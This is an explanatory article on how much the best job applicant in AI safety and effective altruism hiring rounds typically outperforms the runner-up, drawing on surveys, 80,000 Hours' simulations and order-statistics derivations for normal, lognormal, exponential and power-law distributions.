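# Applicant pool depth and the quality gap between top AI safety job candidates

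## What the gap between first and second choice means

An employer's first choice for a job may be only slightly better than the second, or better by most of what the job is worth. People now debate how large this gap usually is in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many openings at the field's research groups, policy institutes, foundations and teams inside AI companies draw very large numbers of applicants. *Hiring Associate*, a job advertisement from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the problem of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (Ball, 2025) reports on about 25 applications for jobs in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that overlaps heavily with AI safety. Every listing drew hundreds of candidates,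 and one, at the foundation Open Philanthropy, drew more than 1,200.

Even with that many applicants, employers tend to say that their second choice would be noticeably worse than their first. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* surveyed 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. One question was how much money their organisation would need to receive before they would be indifferent between hiring their second choice and hiring their first. The answers averaged $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. The medians, given in a reply to Ball, were lower, at $50,000 and $225,000, so a few very high answers pulled the averages up. These figures are rough. The respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, some found the questions too difficult, and their answers typically spanned two or three orders of magnitude. They also did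 not speak for AI safety in particular.

In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, Hobbhahn (2023) described reaching the final stages at several AI safety organisations in 2022 without getting an offer. Each time, he thought the person who got the job was clearly a better fit. He then ran hiring for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and found far more good applicants than positions.

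### Why the size of the gap matters

Suppose a first choice would do $300,000 worth of good work in a year and the runner-up would do $270,000 worth. If the first choice declines, the employer hires the runner-up and loses $30,000 worth of work. That difference is the first choice's direct contribution to the role, a tenth of what they would appear to accomplish. The usual word for this is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the role as well if the chosen person declined. A candidate with an offer can use it to judge how much accepting matters, and an employer can use it to decide how long to search. Ball suspected that for most roles a handful of interviews from an existing list of job-seekers would find someone decent, and that months of tests add little. Someone replied that even a slightly worse hire could easily take up more than 60 hours a year of colleagues' time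 in extra management.

The subtraction assumes that the employer would hire the runner-up. Many employers have a hiring bar and would rather leave a role empty than hire someone below it. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that when a strong candidate turns down Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the result is often one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. He was advertising for applicants at the time and had reason to stress scarcity, though he also reported that the foundation routinely closes rounds with fewer hires than it planned. When the role would otherwise stay empty, the first choice should be compared with no hire at all, which is usually a larger loss. The leaders who responded to Rethink Priorities put the cost of leaving a role unfilled at $272,222 on average for a junior post and $1,450,000 for a senior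 one. By those averages, hiring the second choice instead of the first loses about a third as much value as hiring nobody.

In *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out that taking a job frees the runner-up, who may go on to do useful work elsewhere. The gap therefore measures only the difference in direct contribution to one role, and the full effect of accepting or declining can be larger or smaller.

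### How a round runs

A hiring round usually opens with a form, where applicants submit a CV and some written answers. Fellowships (fixed-term research or training programmes) work in much the same way. yeedrag (2025) reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending about an hour on the first form for a programme called MARS and two more hours on second-round questions about its projects.

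Staff then screen the forms. Rounds this large need several markers, and some are harsher than others. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective*, written after a 2023 fellowship round with about 600 applications, proposes that one person mark everyone's first answer, another mark everyone's second answer, and so on, so that a harsh marker does not ruin particular applicants' chances.

Candidates who pass the earlier rounds often take a work test, a sample of the job under controlled conditions. For one fellowship, yeedrag took a coding assessment with a choice of problems, picked a variant of byte-pair encoding (a method of cutting text into pieces for a language model), and scored 600 out of 600. Two people with perfect scores may differ widely in ability, so the selector can't use the test to choose between them.

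Hobbhahn estimated that a company then has between 3 and 10 hours of interviews, besides the CV, on which to judge a candidate. Some employers add a paid or unpaid trial. 80,000 Hours always does, and its trial takes days of both sides' time. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a large fellowship for AI safety researchers, carried out 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees put the most trust in having worked with a person, or in a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew.

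Then the employer makes an offer. The candidate may hold others, and ERA noted that some of these were "exploding" offers, which lapse unless the candidate answers quickly. If the first choice declines, the employer may turn to a waitlist (a ranked list of people it would still accept), reopen the round, or leave the place empty. The gap has a practical effect only once the first choice has declined, and even then the employer will see just one of the two people at work.

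### Scores, performance and value

People who argue about the gap are often talking about different quantities. The gap in selection scores is the one the employer sees. The gap in later performance is the difference in how well each person would do the job. The gap in the value of the work is the difference in what that performance would achieve for the organisation or the world. Five invented candidates for a single post show how these gaps can differ.

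| Candidate | Selection score | Performance over a year | Value in a routine role | Value in a high-stakes role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 88 | 74 | $74,000 | $300,000 |
| Ben | 86 | 71 | $71,000 | $198,000 |
| Chloe | 79 | 78 | $78,000 | $522,000 |
| Dev | 74 | 62 | $62,000 | $57,000 |
| Esra | 66 | 55 | $55,000 | $22,000 |

The performance column shows the score each candidate would earn after a year in the job. A real employer couldn't complete this column, because only one of the five gets the job. Each point is worth $1,000 in the routine role, while value doubles with every five points in the high-stakes role. The high-stakes role might be that of a grantmaker whose slightly better judgement decides where very large sums go.

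Ana is the first choice and Ben the second. They are 2 points apart in score and 3 points apart in performance. If Ana declines and Ben takes the job, the employer loses $3,000 of value in the routine role and $102,000 in the high-stakes one, even though the difference in their performance is the same in both roles.

Chloe came third on the tests but would have been the best of the five at the job. If she had scored 87 and ranked second, Ana's refusal would have gained the employer 4 points of performance. The terms "first choice" and "best candidate" therefore need to stay distinct. The first-to-second gap is the difference in quality between the best and second-best candidates in a round. Measured by performance, those are Chloe and Ana, whom the employer would not have thought to compare, and the gap is 4 points.

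An employer who remembers that the top candidate was far ahead is remembering scores and impressions. Rethink Priorities asked leaders about value, which they had to infer from those impressions and whatever they had since learned about the person they hired. Someone replying to Ball pointed out that the respondents probably knew what their first choices had gone on to do in the job, while the backup choices were more of an abstraction. This could deflate the answers if the hire disappointed, but the person replying expected it to inflate them.

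When an employer fills several places, the comparison that matters is the marginal gap, which is the difference between the last person accepted and the first person turned away. With three places, Ana, Ben and Chloe get in and Dev does not, so the marginal gap is the 5 points of score between Chloe and Dev, or 16 points of performance. *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that Open Philanthropy hired five people from its 2018 round for research analysts. If one of the five had declined, the replacement would have been whoever ranked sixth.

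### The statistical vocabulary

An order statistic is the value at a given rank in a sample. In the performance column, the highest is 78 and the second highest is 74. Adding candidates can raise these two numbers but can't lower them. Most of the argument about large pools is over whether the two numbers rise together or the gap between them widens.

The usual unit for comparing gaps across different scales is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely values spread around their average. Suppose all the applicants for the post, including the hundreds who never reached the final five, averaged 60 on the selection score with an SD of 10. Ana's 88 is then 2.8 SD above average, Ben's 86 is 2.6, and the gap between them is 0.2 SD.

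How rare such people are depends on the shape of the distribution. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one person in 6 is more than one SD above the average, one in 44 more than two, and one in 740 more than three. The best people lie close together. Height is roughly normally distributed. If men average 175 cm with an SD of 7 cm, a man two SD above average is 189 cm tall, and a man three SD above average is 196 cm, which is much rarer but only 4% taller.

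In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few people far exceed the rest. The standard example is the lognormal, in which each further SD on the underlying normal distribution multiplies the result instead of adding to it. If one SD doubles output, a person two SD above the median produces 4 times as much as the median person, and a person three SD above produces 8 times as much. The high-stakes column of the table follows the same rule, converting normally distributed performance into lognormally distributed value. 80,000 Hours notes that incomes and academic citations look more like this than like height. A power law is a related distribution whose far tail thins out even more slowly.

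Validity is the correlation between a selection score and later performance. It runs from 0, where the score is no help in predicting performance, to 1, where it predicts perfectly. At a validity of 0.5, a candidate who scores 2 SD above average will on average perform 1 SD above average, and Ana's 0.2 SD lead over Ben in score becomes an expected lead of 0.1 SD in performance. Zurek (2026) reviews what people in the field have published about hiring in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* and says that even the best assessment methods are only moderately correlated with job performance.

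This is hard to check among people already selected for high scores because of range restriction, which weakens a correlation when it is measured only within such a group. If a test has a validity of 0.5 and both scores and performance are normally distributed, the correlation among applicants who scored in the top tenth is about 0.23. The test hasn't become worse, but these applicants differ much less in their scores than the full pool does, and nearly as much in everything the test doesn't capture.

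The number of applicants can be misleading, because the effective pool includes only those who could do the job and would accept it. If 400 people apply, 340 lack a necessary skill and 20 of the rest would turn the offer down, the effective pool is 40. It can be far smaller. Zurek writes that, anecdotally, many openings for generalists in AI safety attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations.

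That is one reason people still describe the field as talent-constrained, meaning that a lack of suitable people holds it back more than a lack of money. The term has been in use since at least 2015, when 80,000 Hours applied it to causes where the bottleneck is finding people with a specific skill set, a definition that doesn't mention how many people apply. *Is EA bottlenecked*, by agent18, quotes the passage.

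### Two answers

A large pool may make the second choice nearly as good as the first, because when more people apply, the top candidates are closer in ability. Alternatively, the best candidate may stand out however many people apply, because in some work a few people are far better than everyone else, and a larger pool is more likely to include one of them. 80,000 Hours explored this second possibility with a spreadsheet model.

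Both can be mathematically sound, so the disagreement comes down to facts about particular jobs. These include whether performance is distributed more like height or more like income, how well selectors can measure it, and how many applicants are real contenders. If selectors measure performance poorly, a wide gap in scores may be little guide to who would do the work better. A larger pool does not obviously help, since GovAI says in *Hiring Manager*, another job advertisement, that picking the best fellowship cohort gets progressively harder with applications in the thousands or tens of thousands. If an employer would seriously consider only four of its 1,200 applicants, it is choosing from a pool of four.

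## The case that a large pool makes the second choice nearly as good

Some readers of 80,000 Hours see no point in applying for popular jobs because they assume another applicant would do almost as well. If applicant quality follows a normal distribution, they are right that the runner-up is usually close behind, and we can calculate how close.

The higher a threshold is on the normal curve, the closer the people above it are to it on average. People more than 1 SD above average exceed that threshold by an average of 0.53 SD. The figure falls to 0.37 SD for a threshold of 2 SD and 0.28 SD for a threshold of 3 SD. If the threshold is the second-best applicant's level, only the best applicant is above it, and their average lead is the average excess at that level. A larger pool has a better second-best applicant, which raises the threshold and shrinks the lead.

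Francis Galton raised this problem in 1902, in a paper on how to divide prize money between first and second place. Pearson wrote in *Life of Francis Galton* that he knew of nobody before Galton who had treated a population as separate individuals with intervals between them, instead of as a smooth curve.

### Deriving the expected gap

Let F(x) be the share of the population whose quality is below some level x, and let n people apply, each a random draw from that population. The level x falls between the best and second-best applicants when exactly one applicant is above it. The chance that any particular applicant is above x is 1 − F(x). The chance that the other n − 1 are all below it is F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n applicants could be the one on top, so the product has to be multiplied by n. Adding up over every level gives the expected gap:

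expected gap = ∫ n × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − F(x)) dx

The gap between the top two applicants is the part of the scale with exactly one applicant above it. The integral gives the gap's average length by multiplying the width of each tiny piece of the scale by the chance that exactly one applicant scores above it, then adding the results.

With ten applicants, the chance that the population average falls between the best and second-best applicants is about 1%, because several applicants are usually above average. The chance peaks at 1.28 SD above average, where F(x) is 0.9 and the chance is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 39%. At 3 SD it is about 1%, because usually no applicant scores that high. Integrating the chance over all values of x gives an average gap of 0.54 SD.

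The same calculation for larger pools gives the following averages, in SDs above the population average.

| Applicants (n) | Best | Second best | Gap | 1/√(2 ln n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.15 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.95 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The figures for a pool of ten match those in *Expected values of normal order statistics*, a reference table for small samples, and Pearson gives the same 0.36 for a pool of a hundred.

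### How slowly the gap shrinks

The last column is an approximation that improves as the pool grows (ln is the natural logarithm). *Does exceptionalism persist as sample size gets large* (2011), a thread on a mathematics forum, gives one derivation. The best of n applicants is roughly √(2 ln n) SDs above average. The nth person to apply has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far, and if they are, they raise the top score by the gap between first and second. So the average gap is n times the average improvement that the nth applicant brings. That improvement is roughly the slope of √(2 ln n), which is 1/(n√(2 ln n)), so the gap is about 1/√(2 ln n) SDs.

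In a pool of 100, the last person to apply raises the expected quality of the best candidate by about 0.004 standard deviations (SD), and in a pool of 1,000 by about 0.0003 SD. Simulations by 80,000 Hours found the same steep decline in the value of each additional applicant.

The gap itself shrinks much more slowly. Because the logarithm is under a square root, halving the gap means raising the number of applicants to roughly its fourth power, from 100 to about 100 million. The gap keeps falling, to 0.25 SD at 10,000 applicants and 0.20 SD at a million, although 80,000 Hours describes it as levelling out at around 0.3 SD and it looks that way on a chart. It approaches zero but never reaches it in a finite pool. The forum thread began with the question of whether it is more surprising for the tallest person to be an inch taller than the next tallest in a group of 100 or in a group of a billion.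 If men's heights have an SD of 7 cm, the expected gap is 2.5 cm, almost exactly an inch, among 100 men and about 1.1 cm among a billion.

The gap between the top two candidates therefore shrinks little further once a pool reaches a few hundred applicants. An employer with 1,200 applicants can expect a better first choice than one with 300, but the runner-up will be about as far behind.

These are averages, and single rounds vary a lot around them. The thread cites a 2009 proof by Mudholkar, Chaubey and Tian of how the gap varies in very large samples. A commenter noticed that their result is an exponential distribution, in which small gaps are the most common and large ones are unusual but not extremely rare. With 1,000 applicants, the median gap is about 0.2 SD, and in roughly one round in seven the gap is more than twice the average. So one round in which the first choice was far ahead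 doesn't rule out a normal distribution of quality.

### Rounds with many places

People are closer together further down the ranking. Among 100 people, Pearson puts the second and third 0.20 SD apart, a little over half the gap between the first and second. When an employer fills many places, the gap between the last person hired and the next candidate is one of these smaller gaps.

Kreider (2026), in *A Spacing Estimator*, gives a short formula for them. If f(x) is the density of the distribution at the cutoff (the height of the curve there), a narrow band of width w around the cutoff contains about n × f(x) × w applicants. One applicant therefore takes up a width of about

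marginal gap ≈ 1 / (n × f(x))

Kreider reports that the estimate is very accurate near the middle of a ranking and off by up to about 20% in the tails. For a normally distributed pool of 100, it is close even at the very top, giving 0.375 SD compared with the exact value of 0.360 SD.

The MATS fellowship shows how small this number can get. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants, 126 offers and 63 people on the waitlist. If applicants' quality fell on a single normal scale and MATS made offers to the top 126, they would be the top 5.7%, and the cutoff would be 1.58 SD above average. The density there is 0.115, so the marginal gap is 1/(2,203 × 0.115), or about 0.004 SD. The expected gap between the best and second-best applicants in the same pool is nearly seventy times as large. Even the last person on the waitlist would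 be only 0.21 SD below the last person with an offer. On these assumptions, if the person with the last offer turned it down, no test could tell them apart from their replacement.

But each MATS research stream (a mentor or a small team) ranks its own applicants separately, and the program places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an earlier cohort in which MATS invited the people at the top of each mentor's list and sent further invitations when someone declined. A fellow's replacement is then the next person on one list, who may be far from the 127th-best applicant overall. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams with lists of 5 to 24 names. If a stream has ten candidates, the expected gap between the last person accepted and the next candidate is 0.54 SD with one place and 0.35 SD with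 two. Both gaps are around a hundred times the figure for a single large round. However, the candidates on a stream's list have already passed earlier stages and probably differ less than the full pool, so one SD among them represents a smaller difference in quality.

The more the streams disagree about applicants, the less well the single-scale picture holds. MATS gives applicants a central score, and the correlation between that score and a stream's own ranking ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, with seven of the 25 correlations below zero. The lists are short, so the correlations are noisy, but some of the disagreement is real. MATS (2026) found that streams in interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models, gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The streams do share some idea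 of a strong applicant, since people with higher central scores tended to appear on more lists, but the correlation in MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* is only 0.25. Applicants don't treat the places as interchangeable either. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted an offer went to the stream they had put first. These differences make the fellowship closer to many small, overlapping selection rounds than to one large one.

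The formula better fits an employer that hires several people for the same kind of job. 80,000 Hours spoke to one organisation that was trying to hire ten people at once. Unlike others 80,000 Hours had talked to, it thought it had lots of similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them at the margin. In a normally distributed pool of 1,000, the tenth and eleventh candidates are about 0.04 SD apart, roughly an eighth of the gap between the first and second. In 80,000 Hours' lognormal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh is a twentieth of the gap between the top two. This employer would have had trouble choosing under either distribution, so its experience is no evidence for one over the other.

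80,000 Hours adds that the same thing can happen gradually. If an organisation grows faster than its pool of plausible applicants, it hires the best applicants first, and each new hire comes from further down the ranking, where applicants are closer in quality.

### Who decides to apply

People choose whether to apply for a job, so real applicants are not the random draws from a population assumed so far. 80,000 Hours points out that this may narrow the field at both ends. Someone who would be very bad at a job is unlikely to consider it, and someone far too good for it will look for a more senior one. The differences among the top applicants could then be much smaller than those in the wider population. Pearson quotes Galton's earlier remark that many people stay out of competitions because they know it would be futile to enter.

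Self-selection makes the second choice nearly as good as the first only if it keeps the strongest people away. If only weak people stay away, the gap barely changes, because the best and second-best applicants are still the same two people. Among 100 applicants who are all above the population average, the expected gap is 0.33 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for a random hundred. But if nobody more than 2 SD above average applies, the expected gap among 100 applicants falls to about 0.12 SD, because the top applicants cluster just below that limit.

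There is some sign that a large pool makes the second choice nearly as good. 80,000 Hours says it has often found that the best candidates need strong encouragement to apply, because they are busy or underrate themselves. But an employer could also recruit one of these candidates, who might be much stronger than everyone who applied unprompted.

Occupational psychologists have measured how much less applicants for a single job vary than broader groups do, mostly with tests of general cognitive ability. Sackett and Ostgaard, in *Job-Specific Applicant Pools and National Norms for Cognitive Ability Tests* (1994), compared applicants for each of 80 jobs with a large sample of applicants for many jobs. Except in the simplest jobs, the SD among applicants for a single job was 10% lower on average. Lang, Kersting and Hülsheger (2010), in *Range shrinkage of cognitive ability test scores in job-specific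 German applicant pools*, found SDs 10 to 12% below national norms among 8,276 applicants for nine government jobs. If the whole distribution narrows evenly by 10%, the gap between the top two of 1,000 applicants only falls from 0.29 to 0.26 SD.

*Naturally Occurring Selection* (2019) reports that applicant pools were substantially less varied than Sackett and Ostgaard had found. *Supplementary Materials*, an appendix on the database of the Wonderlic test, which Sackett and Ostgaard also used, follows 21 occupations through four waves of data. The average SD within these occupations fell by 23%, from 7.53 to 5.83. But the estimated national SD fell by about as much in the same data, which the appendix calls unexpected because that figure is normally very stable. Some of the fall may therefore come from how the data were collected. For personality, *Job-specific applicant pools and national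 norms for personality scales* found a reduction of only about 4% across 111 jobs.

None of these jobs was in AI safety. The gap between top candidates also depends on whether the people missing from a pool are strong or weak, which an overall standard deviation can't show.

### What has to be true, and what 0.3 SD is worth

This view holds in a particular round only if performance stays close to normally distributed out to the top one in a thousand, where the leading candidates are. Ordinary data provide little evidence about this. MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports scores on a test of research judgement for 291 people whom no stream later ranked. The mean and median were both 50.4, and the quartiles were 44.7 and 55.2, which is roughly symmetrical, as a normal distribution would be. But a distribution can look normal in the middle and still have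 a long upper tail, and research output may not follow the same distribution as test scores.

The pool of qualified applicants also has to be large. If only ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, the expected gap is 0.54 standard deviations, measured within the qualified population. All of these figures are gaps in performance, not in selection scores.

If all of this holds, the second choice is about 0.3 SD worse than the first. Whether that is "nearly as good" depends on how much an SD is worth. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, put the SD of the dollar value of workers' output at no less than 40% of the average salary for the job. They add that it would be larger among applicants than among existing staff, because employers have already selected the staff.

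For a junior post that pays $100,000, one SD is worth at least $40,000 a year, so the 0.29 SD gap in a pool of 1,000 costs the employer about $11,500 a year, or $34,000 if the person stays for three years. The median answer for a junior post in the Rethink Priorities survey was higher, at $50,000, but 40% of salary is a minimum value for one SD, so a normal distribution could easily produce a gap that large.

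The method matches the answers less well for senior posts. For a post that pays $200,000, it gives a loss of about $69,000 over three years, while the median answer was $225,000. For the loss to be that large, one SD of performance would have to be worth about $260,000 a year, or 1.3 times the salary. In some jobs it may well be worth that much. If a grantmaker directs $20 million a year, and each SD of judgement makes the grants do 5% more good, an SD is worth $1 million a year. Hiring a runner-up 0.29 SD behind the first choice would then cost about $290,000 a year, even with a thousand applicants and a perfectly normal distribution.

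## The case that the best candidate stands out however many apply

In 2019, 80,000 Hours argued that in some jobs, a larger applicant pool increases the loss from hiring the runner-up instead of the first choice. Under a normal distribution a larger pool never does this, though settling for a runner-up 0.29 SD behind can still be a serious loss. Organisations with plenty of applicants had told 80,000 Hours that losing their favourite was a significant setback, and that they sometimes left the post empty afterwards. The author built a model in Excel to see how that could happen.

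### The 80,000 Hours simulation

The spreadsheet fills applicant pools of different sizes with random draws and records how good the best applicant is and how far behind the second best is. The first version draws from a normal distribution, and the gap shrinks as the pool grows. The second version raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each normal draw, which produces a lognormal distribution. If the normal draws have an SD of 1, an applicant whose draw is 1 SD above average is 2.7 times as productive as the median applicant, and one whose draw is 3 SD above average is 20 times as productive.

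In the lognormal version, the gap between the top two candidates widens as more people apply. The author found this the most surprising result, since most people expect a larger pool to make the best candidate easier to replace.

80,000 Hours explains the result by two opposing effects. A larger pool contains more people who might come close to the best applicant, which narrows the gap. It is also more likely to contain someone from the far end of the tail who is much better than everyone else, which widens it. The gap widens overall only if productivity varies enough, which is usually measured by σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the underlying normal distribution. 80,000 Hours found that the gap stayed constant at a σ of 0.4 and grew almost in proportion to the number of applicants at high values.

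The article also suggests that when output varies a lot, the 1,000th applicant could be almost as useful to the employer as the 100th. For that to happen, the gap between the two best applicants would have to grow nearly tenfold when the pool does, because the nth applicant's expected contribution is the gap divided by n. With σ at 1, the gap widens, but the expected contribution still falls about sixfold, from about 0.046 times the median applicant's output for the 100th applicant to about 0.008 for the 1,000th. Under a normal distribution, it falls about twelvefold.

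The author was very unsure whether the model fits real jobs, and wanted more research on how performance is distributed. The model assumes that extra applicants come from the same population as earlier ones. A longer search is worth more than the model implies if the best people need persuading, and less if the most suitable people apply first. The model also leaves out the time both sides spend on applications, and assumes that the employer assesses candidates perfectly. In a later spreadsheet, the author multiplied each person's true productivity by a random error, typically between 0.4 and 2.2. The results supported the author's guess that errors shrink the gaps by a roughly fixed proportion. The author ends the article by acknowledging that employers may be mistaken, and that the second-best candidate may be better than they think.

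According to the article, a larger pool also makes it harder for any one applicant to be the best. In a pool of 100, a person has to be 2 SD above average to have a 10% chance of being the best. A heavy tail changes how much the employer gains when the best person accepts, but it doesn't improve an applicant's odds, because raising e to the power of everyone's score preserves the ranking.

### What different tails do to the gap

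The simulation covers two distributions, but the threshold reasoning used for the normal distribution also gives the gap for others. Under a normal distribution, people above a threshold exceed it by less, on average, as the threshold rises.

If candidate quality follows an exponential distribution, the best applicant leads the second best by one SD on average, whether 10 people apply or 10,000. The share of people above a level x is e^(−λx), where λ sets how quickly people become rarer as x rises, and both the average and the SD are 1/λ. People above any threshold exceed it by 1/λ on average, including when the threshold is the second-best applicant's level.

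Lower in the ranking, k people are above the applicant in rank k + 1. Each of them exceeds that applicant by 1/λ on average, but the next person up is the lowest of the k, and the smallest of k independent exponential amounts averages 1/k of a single one. This gives:

gap between ranks k and k + 1 = 1/(kλ)

The second-best applicant is therefore 0.5 SD ahead of the third-best, and the tenth-best is 0.1 SD ahead of the eleventh-best.

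In a power law, the excess grows in proportion to the threshold. The share of people above x falls as x^(−α), so if the index α is 3, doubling the threshold leaves an eighth as many people above it. A lower α means a heavier tail. As long as α is above 1, people above a threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold. The ratio of first to second therefore has the same mean in a pool of any size:

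average ratio of first to second = α/(α − 1)

With α at 3, the best applicant is on average 1.5 times as good as the second best, and with α at 2, twice as good. These ratios stay the same as the pool grows, but the top applicants get better, so the absolute gap between them widens. The quality level that one applicant in n exceeds is proportional to n^(1/α), and the gap grows at the same rate. With α at 3, going from 100 applicants to 1,000 multiplies the gap by about 2.15.

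The average ratio overstates the gap between the first and second choices in a typical round. When α is 3, the average is 1.5 because a few rounds have very large leads, but in half of all rounds the first choice is less than 1.26 times as good as the second.

The lognormal is the awkward case, because the gap can shrink or grow. Let b be the level on the underlying normal scale that one applicant in n exceeds, which is 2.33 for a pool of 100 and 3.09 for a pool of 1,000. On that scale, the top two applicants are roughly 1/b apart. Converting to productivity stretches a small distance near b by a factor of σ × e^(σb), so

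gap ≈ σ × e^(σb) / b

As the pool grows, b rises, which produces the two effects in the 80,000 Hours article. Dividing by a larger b brings the top applicants closer together, while e^(σb) moves them further apart. If b rises by a small amount d, the first effect reduces the gap by a fraction d/b and the second increases it by a fraction σd. The gap therefore grows with the pool once σ is above about 1/b, which is 0.43 for a pool of 100 and 0.32 for a pool of 1,000.

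By this rule, the article's constant-gap value of 0.4 is the break-even point for a pool of about 160. Exact integration gives similar results. With σ at 0.4, the gap is 0.39 times the median applicant's output with 10 applicants, 0.39 with 100 and 0.42 with 1,000, which would look flat in a simulation. The rule is a little too strict for larger pools. With σ at 0.3, below both of the rule's thresholds, the gap is already the same for 100 applicants as for 1,000.

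So a larger pool can widen the gap even without extreme differences in output. With σ at 0.3, someone 1 SD above the median produces 35% more than the median person, and someone at the one-in-a-thousand level about 2.5 times as much. In the earlier example where each SD doubled output, σ was 0.69, well above the break-even point.

### Absolute and relative gaps

As the pool grows, the gap in output between the first and second choice can widen even though the ratio between them shrinks. Under a lognormal distribution, the ratio is e raised to σ times their distance on the normal scale. That distance shrinks as the pool grows, so the ratio does too, whatever σ is. With σ at 1, a typical first choice is 1.43 times as good as the second in a pool of 100 and 1.33 times as good in a pool of 1,000, while the absolute gap grows from 4.6 to 7.6 times the median applicant's output.

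Suppose the median applicant for a post would do $20,000 worth of work a year. With 100 applicants, the employer loses about $92,000 a year by hiring the runner-up, and with 1,000 applicants it loses about $152,000. If an extra $120,000 a year would secure the first choice, the employer should offer it when there are 1,000 applicants but not when there are 100. The absolute gap is the right figure for this decision and any other in which the employer could spend the money or time on something else.

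The ratio matters when an employer is trading off people's time, such as when the first choice will only work part-time. At the typical ratios above, the first choice would match a full-time runner-up by working 70% of full-time with 100 applicants, or 75% with 1,000. Candidates may need both the ratio and the absolute gap. The ratio shows how much of their apparent contribution would happen without them, but they should compare the absolute gaps when choosing between two offers.

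The table gives the average gap for all four distributions. The ratios are geometric means. A few extreme rounds distort a geometric mean less than they distort an ordinary average, so the power law's ratio is 1.40 rather than 1.5.

| Distribution | Gap, 100 applicants | Gap, 1,000 applicants | Typical ratio, 100 applicants | Typical ratio, 1,000 applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal (average 1, SD 0.4) | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
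| Exponential (average 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Lognormal (median 1, σ = 1) | 4.59 | 7.59 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| Power law (minimum 1, α = 3) | 2.10 | 4.51 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The gap sizes depend on the values chosen for the SD, σ and α, so the lognormal row doesn't show that lognormal gaps are always larger than power-law ones. The direction of change is more informative. Only the power law keeps the ratio constant, and none of the four distributions makes it grow.

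### What hiring managers report

Several people who have hired for effective altruism organisations describe a wide gap between their first and second choices. One said that the top candidate was far ahead of the second for some of that year's roles. Another manager joined one such organisation in 2015 to do two jobs at once, and understood at the time that neither job had a second-choice candidate with the same qualifications. The employer said it would otherwise have left one of the two posts empty.

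A third manager looked back over about 20 operations roles and guessed that around 15 had an alternative candidate who seemed worth hiring, which leaves about a quarter without one. The estimate doesn't show how large the gap was in the other rounds, since a runner-up can be worth hiring and still be much worse than the first choice. The manager was also sceptical of using such memories, because they only record who looked best during the hiring round.

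*More sharing of top candidates*, a memo written for a 2025 meeting of effective altruism leaders, suggests otherwise. It proposes that employers pass on the names of candidates who got far in a hiring round, often to the last stage, but received no offer. These candidates had impressed the employer but perhaps weren't the perfect fit for the role. If many of them are good enough to recommend to another organisation, some of the gap between them and the person hired reflects fit with one job rather than general ability.

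None of this shows which of the four distributions is right. Even a normal distribution occasionally produces a large lead, and managers are likely to remember those rounds. A better test would be whether large leads are more common in large rounds than in small ones, as the lognormal model predicts, but these managers didn't say how many people had applied.

Some claimed gaps are much larger than any in the table. In the discussion under *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, one person suggested that a long search might be worthwhile if the best person for a job is five to ten times better than the next best. Ball did not believe in differences of that size, especially in communications, fundraising and programme work, and asked what would follow if the real difference were a fraction of 1%. Under a power law with α = 3, the first choice is at least five times as good as the second in 0.8%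 of rounds and at least ten times as good in 0.1%. For the ratio to average five, the tail would have to be extremely heavy, with α = 1.25. A heavy-tailed distribution can easily make the first choice 30% or 40% better than the second without making fivefold leads common.

### A third of the role's value

In the same discussion, one person suggested a more moderate estimate. They proposed starting from survey data that put the difference between the first and second choice at about a third of the position's value, and then adjusting downward. That figure comes from averages in the Rethink Priorities survey, where the loss from hiring the second choice for a junior post ($88,737) is 33% of the loss from leaving the role empty ($272,222). For a senior post, the share is 31%.

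The person who cited the figure thought it was implausibly high for most roles. If the second choice is worth about 68% as much as the first, an employer should be equally happy with the first choice working 0.68 of full-time or the second choice working full-time, for the same salary and management overhead. Similarly, a team of three should hardly care whether it hires its top two candidates and leaves the last place empty, or fills all three places with the candidates ranked third, fourth and fifth. They accepted that some roles might be like this, but wanted strong reasons to believe that gaps are much larger in effective altruism than in other professional fields.

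Ball replied that she gave the survey no weight because of a possible echo chamber and because it had only seven respondents. The main survey had 25 respondents, and seven was the number in a smaller companion survey of other organisations. Ball would have preferred an outside consulting firm to estimate what great hires are worth and how far the second choice falls short, but she did not answer the objection itself.

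Part of the answer is that the 0.68 comes from dividing one average by another, and a few very large answers can dominate both. Rethink Priorities also calculated a ratio from each person's answers and reported medians of 5 for junior roles and 4 for senior ones. These ratios appear to be the loss from an empty role divided by the loss from taking the second choice. If so, the typical respondent put the gap at a fifth of a junior role's value and a quarter of a senior role's, which makes the part-time equivalents 0.80 and 0.75. For a junior role, that means the employer would accept four days a week from its first choice instead of five from its second, which seems much less strange.

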